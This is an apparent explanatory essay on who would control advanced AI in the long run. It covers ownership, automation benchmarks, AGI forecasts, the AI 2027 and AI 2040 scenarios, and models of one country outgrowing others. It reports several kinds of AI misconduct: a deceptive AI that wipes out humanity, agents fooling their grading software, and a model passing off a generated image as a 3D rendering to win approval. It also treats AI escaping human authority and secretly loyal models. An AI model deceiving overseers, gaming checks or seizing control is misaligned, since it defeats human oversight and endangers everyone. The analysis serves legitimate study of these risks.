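# Who controls advanced AI in the long run: scenarios for power, ownership and mature AI economies

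## What does it mean to control advanced AI in the long run?

The study of long-run control of advanced AI draws on economics, political theory and forecasting. It asks who would direct AI systems once they can do nearly all the work that people do now, who would own the machines, energy and land those systems use, and what kind of economy would result. Because nobody has data on that period, writers build scenarios, which are most useful when their assumptions are explicit.

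The literature is young. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject much of its vocabulary and the idea that a single actor might end up in charge of everything. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in detail an economy run by emulated human minds. Many more economists have taken up the subject since 2025, mostly with growth models in which machines can replace workers.

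### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. This includes an accountant's work but not most of a roofer's, which also requires a robot. People disagree about how close current systems are to AGI. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, calls Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Jagged" means that the model is superb at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task.

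Full automation means that machines can do every task in production. AGI without good robots would not be enough, because some physical tasks would still need people. Under full automation, people might still work for pleasure or because some customers want a human waiter, but production would not require their labour.

Economists divide a country's income into a labour share, which goes to people for their work, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. If an economy earns $100 and $60 of it is pay, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. Total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. Suppose automation multiplies that income by ten while the labour share drops to 10%. Total pay rises from $60 to $100, and the owners' income rises from $40 to $900. Workers as a group are better off, but they have become a minor part of the economy. Total pay is the more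 useful measure for judging living standards, while the labour share is probably more useful for judging influence.

Two more terms describe how many actors hold power. A singleton is a world in which one decision-making body, human, AI or mixed, can settle all major questions and prevent challenges to itself. A world government with a monopoly on advanced AI would qualify, and so would an AI system that had escaped all human authority. In a multipolar outcome, several independent actors hold comparable power over the long term. Many outcomes fall between the two, such as one in which a country dominates its rivals for a generation but cannot stop them from catching up.

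### Directing, owning and governing

"Control" of advanced AI can mean direction, ownership or political power. A person who directs an AI system decides what its developers train it for, which instructions it follows and who may use it. A person who owns it has legal title to the system, or to the company behind it, and a claim on the income. A government that neither directs nor owns the system can still hold political power over the people who do, because it can tax them, regulate them or take their property away.

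Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". By that standard, a legal title gives its holder power only if courts and police will enforce it against someone who objects.

Millions of people can share in the ownership of an AI firm without controlling its model. Suppose pension funds hold all of a firm's shares on behalf of 50 million savers, and the firm pays out its entire annual profit of $500 billion, or $10,000 per saver. No saver can tell the model to do anything. The fund managers vote the shares and could replace the firm's six executives at the next general meeting. Between meetings, the executives decide what the model learns, what it refuses and which customers get it. The firm's offices and data centres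 are all in one country, whose government could seize the firm.

If the government nationalised the firm, the savers would lose their $10,000 a year, but the executives might well stay in their jobs and the model would run as before. If the executives instead secretly trained the model to be loyal to them, share ownership would not change and dividends would still be paid. The government would keep all its legal powers, but it might no longer be able to use them if its tax office and police ran on the same model. If the model stopped following anyone's instructions, 50 million people would still own it, but nobody would direct it.

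A government has already exercised a mild form of control over advanced AI. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, then told customers it was suspending access to both. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives. Anthropic later restored access, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the restrictions had been lifted (*AISN #76*). So a state could halt the sale of one of the world's most capable models without owning it. The episode is weaker evidence that a state could direct how a model is used, because stopping a model is much easier than making it serve another purpose, and the company cooperated.

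Anthropic's choices show what directing AI looks like in ordinary times. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and any customer can use it. To use Mythos, the less restricted version, organisations must apply and pass a verification programme. A private company is therefore making a decision of some public importance when it chooses who gets access to Mythos.

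The pension savers' firm also needs computers, which it may well rent. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. A firm can own its model outright and still depend on a company that rents out the computers and can switch them off. The question of who owns the AI therefore covers at least the software and the hardware, which may have different owners.

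Managers, shareholders and governments have competed for control of large companies for as long as such companies have existed. AI could change how many people's cooperation each of them needs. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have had to rely on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that company heads have needed the support of their boards and senior executives. If loyal AI systems can do the work of those people, a leader can act without them. Whoever directs the AI might then need little else, and the three kinds of control could merge into one.

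### Where the scenarios part company

Writers who begin with the same AGI arrive at very different worlds, and most of the distance between them comes from five questions:

- How many actors hold power?
- Are those actors humans or AIs?
- Does human labour keep its value?
- Do property rights hold?
- Does the result last?

How many actors hold power is a separate question from whether those actors are humans or AIs, though the two are easy to merge because the most familiar story has a single AI taking over. A dictator with obedient machines is a singleton, and so is an AI with no human master. A world of thousands of competing companies, each run by AI systems for ends that no person chose, is multipolar, yet humans have no say in it. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a case in which one actor or a small group gains enough power to "severely disempower a majority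 of people", in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. This definition fits the dictator well but not the thousands of companies, because there humans have lost power without any one actor or small group gaining it.

The questions about labour and property are connected. While people can sell their work, they have an income even if they own nothing, and they can go on strike. If machines make that work worthless, a household lives on what its assets earn or on what somebody gives it. The pension saver with $10,000 a year from the AI firm then relies entirely on a legal claim, after losing the bargaining power that once helped to protect such claims. Whether a scenario's author argued for secure property or just assumed it therefore matters much more if wages vanish than if they hold up.

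Lock-in means that an arrangement of power or values becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. Bad governments have usually ended, and Stead and Hobbs name a leader's death and slow changes in a society's values among the usual causes. They note that values built into AI systems could persist unaffected by either. Permanent misrule warrants far more worry than thirty years of it, so the appropriate level of concern depends heavily on whether lock-in is possible.

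### How far automation has come

The best single measure of AI's progress at paid work is probably the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects that clients might commission from freelancers online, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and small games. Most of the projects came from professionals who had already done them for money. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and input files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

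In October 2025 the best agent's work passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 the figure was 15.8%, for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Its comparison also gave 21.3% for its own Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

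Part of the early rise came from a better setup for the agents. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts. It also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, close to the $200 median cost of having a human do the work.

Hinchcliffe warns that a rate of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to show. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. Each project also counts equally, so a $100 logo weighs as much as a $10,000 design job. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the human working time rose. In minutes, models finished some coding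 and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

Anyone who wants to direct AI workers needs a way to check their work, and in mid-2026 that still took people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators in those tests, and the judge passed 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where humans had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a true rendering of its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch that.

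AI models look less capable on other tests that are closer to everyday jobs. The research group Epoch AI tried the models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. There is less evidence on physical work. Hinchcliffe cites a score of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, but adds that skill in simulation is a long way from a fleet of working robots.

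The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AGI might arrive, collected in April and May 2026 from a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record at prediction. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

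The condition is easy to lose in quotation. Multiply the 80% by the 50%, and the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Even odds come only in the later 2050s. (Multiplying medians from many people's answers is crude, but it shows the direction.)

The panel's forecasts may be too late. The panel also predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and its median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs this test, had estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The panel answered half a year before Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Still, a forecast about software tasks a few months ahead differs from one about every desk job in the economy. The dates for AGI leave out robots, so full automation would presumably come later.

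## Which long-run futures have been worked out in detail, and what do they assume?

A scenario is a story about the future with enough detail to show whether its assumptions can all be true at once. A forecast, such as the expert panel's dates for AGI, instead attaches a probability to an event. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid, and many readers will find it more convincing, but it also makes the scenario less likely. If a story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 33% chance. With ten such steps, the chance falls to 11%.

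Writing out a scenario in detail can expose contradictions in a plan. Suppose a plan promises every household an income from AI companies' profits, and also promises enough competition to make AI very cheap. Working through the accounts year by year would show that the competition erodes the profits meant to fund the income. The AI Futures Project's long scenario *AI 2040* (Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo et al., July 2026) calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny" and argues that most AI policy proposals fail it. If nobody can write a plausible story in which a policy works, that is a fair reason to doubt the policy, but a finished story is weaker evidence in its favor, because a good writer can find a way round most obstacles.

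The research organisation RAND has long used a related technique called assumption-based planning. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that would ruin it if they proved wrong. They then choose early signs that these assumptions are failing and decide in advance how to respond. Readers can apply the same approach to other people's scenarios by ignoring most of the events and looking for the few assumptions on which the outcome depends.

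### Which countries gain

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) sorts eight possible futures by how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of these. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and strengthens the United States, while other countries trail. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

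"The Corked Bottle" requires an accident bad enough to frighten every government that could build AGI, yet mild enough to leave those governments able to act. The other two futures depend on where development happens. Centralised development would presumably help China if it were based there.

These outcomes describe how countries fare, and a country can win the contest while most of its citizens lose their income and influence. "The New '90s", for example, is compatible with an America in which 50 million savers share the leading AI firm's profits and with one in which the firm's six executives keep them all.

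### Speed and centralisation

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also covers whether AI development has a single dominant actor or many competitors. Its other variable is whether AI automates its own research and improves rapidly, or levels off into narrower uses. CFG built five scenarios around these variables, each with two endings. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

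"Plateau" is the slow, decentralised case. Developers run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Small, cheap models spread because the best models are no longer extending their lead. In 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run that uses five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. In one ending the run disappoints, share prices crash, and AI becomes an ordinary tool that almost everyone can afford. In the other ending the run succeeds, a rival publishes a comparable model four months later, and a research collective removes the safeguards from the rival's model. Hackers then overwhelm small firms and local governments until the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models.

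So the same starting assumptions lead to very different distributions of power, depending on whether one training run works. In the second ending, wide access to AI fails to keep power dispersed, because the damage from open models drives governments and customers back to a few closed suppliers.

CFG's "Plateau" scenario got its dates wrong. It had progress levelling off by late 2026, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still rising fast that November. This continued progress removes the scenario's main reason for power to stay dispersed, which was that the leaders had stalled. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so this is not a failed prediction in the usual sense.

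In "Big AI", a few companies sell capable agents that still need human supervision, and investors and governments turn against open models. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive growth at labour's expense. In the other, "silicon blackmail", a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them. Both "Plateau" and "Big AI" stop in 2029, when people still have work to do, so they mostly describe starting points for the long run.

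### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an American company that automates its own AI research with a Chinese rival close behind. The story splits into two endings when the company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it. In one, the company presses on to protect its lead, and the resulting superintelligence wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of officials and executives. Both endings are close to a singleton, with AI in control in the first and a few people in control in the second.

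Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that the story showed roughly their mode, the single most likely date, while their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. A forecaster's median is later than their mode when they think a long delay is quite possible. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

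### AI 2040: Plan A

The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is about how to avoid both of those endings. The AI Futures Project describes it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The group recommends an international deal without expecting it to happen, then predicts what would follow if it did. Critics can therefore fairly judge the figures for growth, jobs and income as forecasts.

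The deal comes in 2029, when the US and China agree not to race to superintelligence. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in the story's 2030, and with it the date is 2040. Kokotajlo gave four principles in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox:

- The two governments buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion.
- Companies publish how they train their models and what values they put in them, though customers' conversations stay private.
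- AI spreads widely, so that firms in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Progress stays reversible, which means that data centres built after the deal get destroyed if the deal collapses.

The last principle addresses the risk that a race resumed after a slowdown could go even faster, because the world's stock of computing keeps growing in the meantime and might be ten or a hundred times larger by then.

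Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed text to the new scenario. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and inspectors there can follow every new one. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors can trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of them. All of these chips go to licensed data centres that both sides monitor. A secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

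The two countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability through the early 2030s and stop in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. By then millions or billions of AI systems are working on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Guards and low-bandwidth connections keep the systems inside their data centres in case some are hostile.

Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the newest AI systems are aligned, governments give those systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people keep the "policy layer". An American president would still run day-to-day policy, but if somebody attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

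This handover is in tension with the principle of reversibility. It is meant to stop any human from overruling the AI on the use of force, and it is hard to see how people could later take that power back against the AI's wishes. Plan A stays multipolar, with many companies and countries, but its most important safeguard may therefore be permanent.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. He sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. These figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

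### What the dividend figures imply

Even with Plan A's slowdown, the economy would grow faster than in any boom in history. Rodriguez and Cox put growth in economic output at about 85% a year by 2032–33, with governments capping it at one doubling a year. In the scenario, the share of Americans with jobs falls from about 62% in 2027 to 8% by 2036–37. By 2033, 60 million AI agents run continuously at 20 times human speed, equivalent to 1.2 billion people working nonstop or around 5 billion working 40-hour weeks.

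The cap exists because small differences in such growth rates soon become large differences in power. In Alexander's example, America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, the American economy is nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start, which is enough for America to crush China.

In the scenario, world output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, according to a footnote cited in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post. That is an average of 70% a year. Doubling every year would give 1,024-fold growth, so "doubling yearly" describes the best years better than the decade as a whole.

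People without jobs live on a Citizen's Dividend. The government sells a limited number of permits for computing and robots and distributes most of the proceeds to all American adults. According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, which quotes the plan, the payment starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. *Introducing Plan A* instead gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

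The starting dividend of $45,000 is consistent with the rest of the scenario. In 2032 the US caps robots at 80 million, and a permit costs around $200,000. If every robot needed a new permit that year, the sales would raise $16 trillion, or about $59,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults, before any fees on computing. But permits cost that much only because companies want far more robots than the cap allows. A government could lower both the price and the dividend by raising the cap.

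The payment would have to grow 22-fold, or by about 180% a year, to rise from $45,000 to $1 million in three years. Output at most doubles each year, so the dividend would take a rapidly growing share. Paying every adult $1 million would cost $270 trillion. If American output were $40 trillion in 2032 and then doubled three times, it would reach $320 trillion, and the dividend would take 84% of it. An economy that doubles every year also needs to spend heavily on new factories, robots and chips, which leaves little room for a payment of that size.

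Alexander explains that the dividend is pegged to computing, which grows faster than output, and that all the dollar amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation. The peg fits the first set of figures, since the deal lets computing and robots quadruple each year. It does not fit Alexander's own figures, which imply an eightfold rise every year and may come from a different draft. The deflation adjustment makes any comparison with output difficult, because $1 million here seems to mean whatever would have cost $1 million before prices collapsed. The sum is probably best read as a claim that people could afford nearly anything robots can make. That claim applies much less to things robots cannot make more of, such as a house on a particular beach.

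Many economists would reject the growth rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) reach 15% a year by 2030 in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. After three years, a $45,000 dividend would be worth $52,000 at 5% annual growth and $68,000 at 15%. Both amounts are far below $1 million, though either would still matter to a household without wages.

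The difference also matters politically, because Plan A relies on a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. Alexander accepts this, writing that if AI brings only a few useful innovations in the 2040s, "I'm wrong about everything".

### The main criticisms

Alexander says that in Plan A, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests. China agrees to the deal because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. The plan also assumes that trustworthy AI advisers and forecasters arrive in time to help voters and politicians pass the dividend.

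A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the scenario complains that readers cannot tell which parts the group wants and which it only considers realistic. The consultant also thinks US and Chinese leaders will worry more about domestic conflict over AI than about the race between their countries. Kokotajlo has moved closer to this view and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

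Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether the U.S. and Chinese governments would agree. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judge that neither government is ready to slow down, though they see plenty for the two to discuss. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting.

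Even a signed deal would have to last from 2029 to 2040. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post points to a missing case, in which the US government takes over the AI companies. The government could use legal powers such as the Defense Production Act, and AI companies are unpopular enough for a candidate to win votes by promising a takeover. The reader doubts that any government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. This seems a serious gap, since nationalisation would give the government both the direction of AI and political power over it. Kokotajlo's principles give no reason to think nationalisation unlikely, though they do imply that it would be undesirable. He objects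 to any wide gap between what the public can use and what a government project has, and to armies of AI under "maybe one president".

Other critics object to Plan A's reliance on chips. If researchers discovered a learning method so efficient that dangerous AI needed only modest hardware, inspecting large data centres would achieve little, and the plan's transparency rules would require them to publish the method. Kokotajlo replies that the regulations mostly cover what people can do with giant computing clusters and do not restrict ideas. The plan's supporters add that companies have less reason to look for such methods if they cannot keep them secret, and that the deal directs progress towards larger training runs. Alexander concedes that a deal between distrustful governments becomes impossible once university-scale hardware is enough for dangerous AI, and treats this as a reason to finish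 within a few decades.

By a rough calculation, if algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year, the hidden 1.5% of chips will need just over ten years to match what all the world's chips could do when the deal began. If efficiency doubles each year, they will need six years, and if it triples, less than four. The plan's comfortable decade therefore requires algorithmic progress to slow considerably, at a time when more AI researchers than ever are at work.

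The consultant also finds the handover too abrupt. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and the systems take charge in 2040, which leaves ordinary citizens little time to understand the change, let alone consent to it. Alexander replies that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it. Kokotajlo says that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. However, the case for hurrying was that treaties decay, secret projects advance and hardware improves, and those pressures would continue even if the research ran late. If alignment takes thirty years, it may not be possible to maintain Plan A's pause for that long.

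No other proposal has a public scenario nearly as detailed as Plan A's, as Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A*, a post from the day after the launch that also calls for competing scenarios. That is a fair defence against critics whose own plans are vague, but it does not make Plan A more likely to work.

### The assumptions side by side

The table lists what each future requires to come about and last. "Either way" means the outcome does not depend on the answer. The RAND futures require almost nothing specific of labour or property, while Plan A has a demanding requirement in every column.

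| Scenario | Number of actors | Labour | Property | Politics | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: The New '90s | One country well ahead | Either way | Either way | Rivals cannot stop or copy the leader | Lasts only as long as the lead |
| RAND: Cold War 2 | Several powers, with China gaining | Either way | Either way | Rivals compete without destroying each other | Lasts while the balance holds |
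| RAND: The Corked Bottle | Several governments acting together | People keep most work, as AGI never arrives | Owners accept limits on what they may build | An accident alarms governments but leaves them working | Nobody restarts development |
| CFG: Plateau | Many developers | AI mostly assists workers | Cheap models stay widely available, at least at first | Governments can react late and still recover | None needed |
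| CFG: Big AI | A few companies | Agents still need human supervision | Firms keep control of models and computing | Governments fail to restrain the firms | Newcomers cannot catch up |
| AI 2027: race | AI systems without human masters | AI no longer needs human workers | Human claims become unenforceable | Fear of China outweighs signs of danger | Extinction |
| AI 2027: slowdown | One small committee | AI can replace the people who might resist | The committee can override other owners | Nobody can remove the committee | Control is irreversible |
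| AI 2040: Plan A | Dozens of companies under US-China rules | 8% of Americans have jobs | Firms stay private, and permit fees reach citizens | The deal holds for about eleven years | Reversible until AI takes the final say over force |

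## Will control end up with one actor or with many?

The scenarios so far range from one committee that rules everything to dozens of companies under shared rules. Which kind of world is more likely depends mostly on whether the first developer of AGI can get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. The strongest army or the largest economy alone would usually fall well short of it.

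### The argument for a singleton

The argument has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leader's gap over its rivals widens.
3. The gap becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The leader uses it.

If any one of them is false, power probably stays divided. But they are not independent, because very fast AI research would also make a wide gap and a decisive advantage more likely.

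*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires. It adds that this progress is getting harder to measure, so outsiders might be slow to notice a change of pace. Limited computing power is the main reason to doubt that automated researchers would greatly speed up progress. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. If training a new model takes four months, a company with a six-month lead can finish only one new generation before its rivals reach its starting point. Good ideas may also get harder to find. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), the research group Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but admits that nobody knows how fast it would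 be, how long it would last or how much of it one project could achieve without outside help.

Faster research does not by itself widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, because rivals can use AI in their own research and copy the leader. Tom Davidson gives examples of copying in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing how performance rose with computing power, and the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. A company that sells access to its model also lets competitors train their own models on its output. Copying could become harder once AI does the research, because few employees would know secrets they could leak. The leading company could also keep its best models off the market.

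Forethought suggests that the owners of a superintelligence could turn a technical lead into domination by building an army very quickly, sabotaging rival projects or disarming other militaries without bloodshed, though it calls these ideas speculative. Other countries would presumably try to deter the leader before it got that far. They could threaten war, or threaten to withhold parts needed for making chips, unless the leader shared its model. Deterrence would be weaker against a group of allied governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain. A private company is the least likely to gain a decisive advantage, because its own government can monitor it and take it over.

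Deterrence works only if rivals act in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the problem as a race between two AI systems, and the same reasoning applies to countries. The leader wins if it can prepare an attack before the rival catches up and prepares a defence. If the rival is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare succeeds easily. If the rival is only 15 days behind and the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the rival is ready 12 days early. After allowing for some randomness in each number, they put the chance of a singleton at almost 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

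Even with no lag, the leader wins if attacks take less time to prepare than defences. In cybersecurity, attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides spend little, because they need only one weakness the defender missed. Heavy spending may favour the defender, who can eventually find and fix most weaknesses. Some defences are ready in advance. For example, a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can already retaliate, unless the leader's AI finds a way to locate or disable them.

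A leader with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. That is one case, and it is doubtful whether the American lead was ever decisive. Forethought points out that an AGI project could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. Other countries would have to trust it to keep choosing well, and some might prefer to steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack the data centres. Forethought therefore recommends that any such project give outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty.

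### How a leader could outgrow everyone else

A country could also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone if its economy grew far larger than all the others. This cannot happen while everyone grows at the same constant rate. If two economies with outputs of 60 and 40 both grow at 5% a year, after 14 years they produce about 119 and 79, and their shares are still 60% and 40%.

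Davidson argues that AGI combined with capable robots would change this pattern. Today a richer country cannot simply buy more workers, because people take decades to raise. If machines could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would in turn produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

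The simplest version of this idea is the equation dY/dt = aY², where Y is a country's output and a is a constant. The growth rate is then aY, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. The solution is 1/Y(t) = 1/Y(0) − at. Since 1/Y falls by the same amount each year in every country, the gap in 1/Y between two countries stays constant. If they start with outputs of 60 and 40, that gap is 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. When the smaller economy reaches 100, the larger one has 1/Y = 1/100 − 1/120 = 1/600, so its output is 600.

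The table shows the path when a is 0.001 a year and the two countries do not trade.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% | 10% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 150% | 11% |

The rival does well by any historical standard but still becomes insignificant next to the leader. It follows exactly the same growth path, eight years and four months behind. If both economies grew at a constant 5% a year, that delay would keep the leader 1.5 times as large forever, which is the 60-to-40 ratio the two countries started with. Here the growth rate keeps rising, so the same delay produces a larger ratio every year.

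The equation gives the leader infinite output before the end of year 17, so it must stop holding at some point, and the outcome depends on what stops it. Suppose growth cannot exceed 60% a year, perhaps because factories take time to build. The leader hits that limit in year 15 and the rival about eight years later, by which time the leader is roughly 150 times as large. Their shares then stop changing, so the leader keeps over 99% of output. Suppose instead that energy and land limit each country's output to 600. The leader then stops growing in year 15 and the rival catches up in year 23, unless the leader has used its temporary lead to claim new resources, for example in space.

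### Trade and copying

If the two countries traded so freely that they grew as a single economy of 100, both would grow at 10% and their shares would stay at 60% and 40%. A leader with more than half of world output can refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else, but a leader with less can't, because the others can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The US has about 25% of world output today. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies already have over half.

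Cutting off trade would hurt even a country that large, because no country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, America would have to rediscover much of what it knows. In Davidson's example, every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level, and the leader still has more than half of the remaining world output. A gradual separation would do less damage. A country that expected its economy to double every year might well accept a short setback in exchange for permanent dominance, though voters who saw their incomes fall might not.

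Copying is the more serious problem for a would-be leader. The equation assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own output, which leaves out anything a rival learns from the leader. In practice, American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Davidson describes American AI systems telling German workers how to build advanced robots with German machines. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of money and might lose customers to Chinese suppliers.

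Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. In the most likely version, a US-led group of countries extends its export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian states behind. A small group that had seized power inside one country might also make this effort.

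Members of such a group would have reason to fear that it would split again. If 51 of 100 equal partners can cut off and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the group together, or that AI might help its members make binding promises. Neither seems very reliable over a long period. A single government would have less to fear because it could stop its own regions from breaking away.

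A company would find this harder than a country would. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI owns $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasts nine more months, the company's capital must double every month to overtake everyone else's. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI, so catching up would take almost nine years, but now considers faster doubling more plausible. The company's government would also have strong reasons to step in long before the company caught up.

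### Would one or many be safer?

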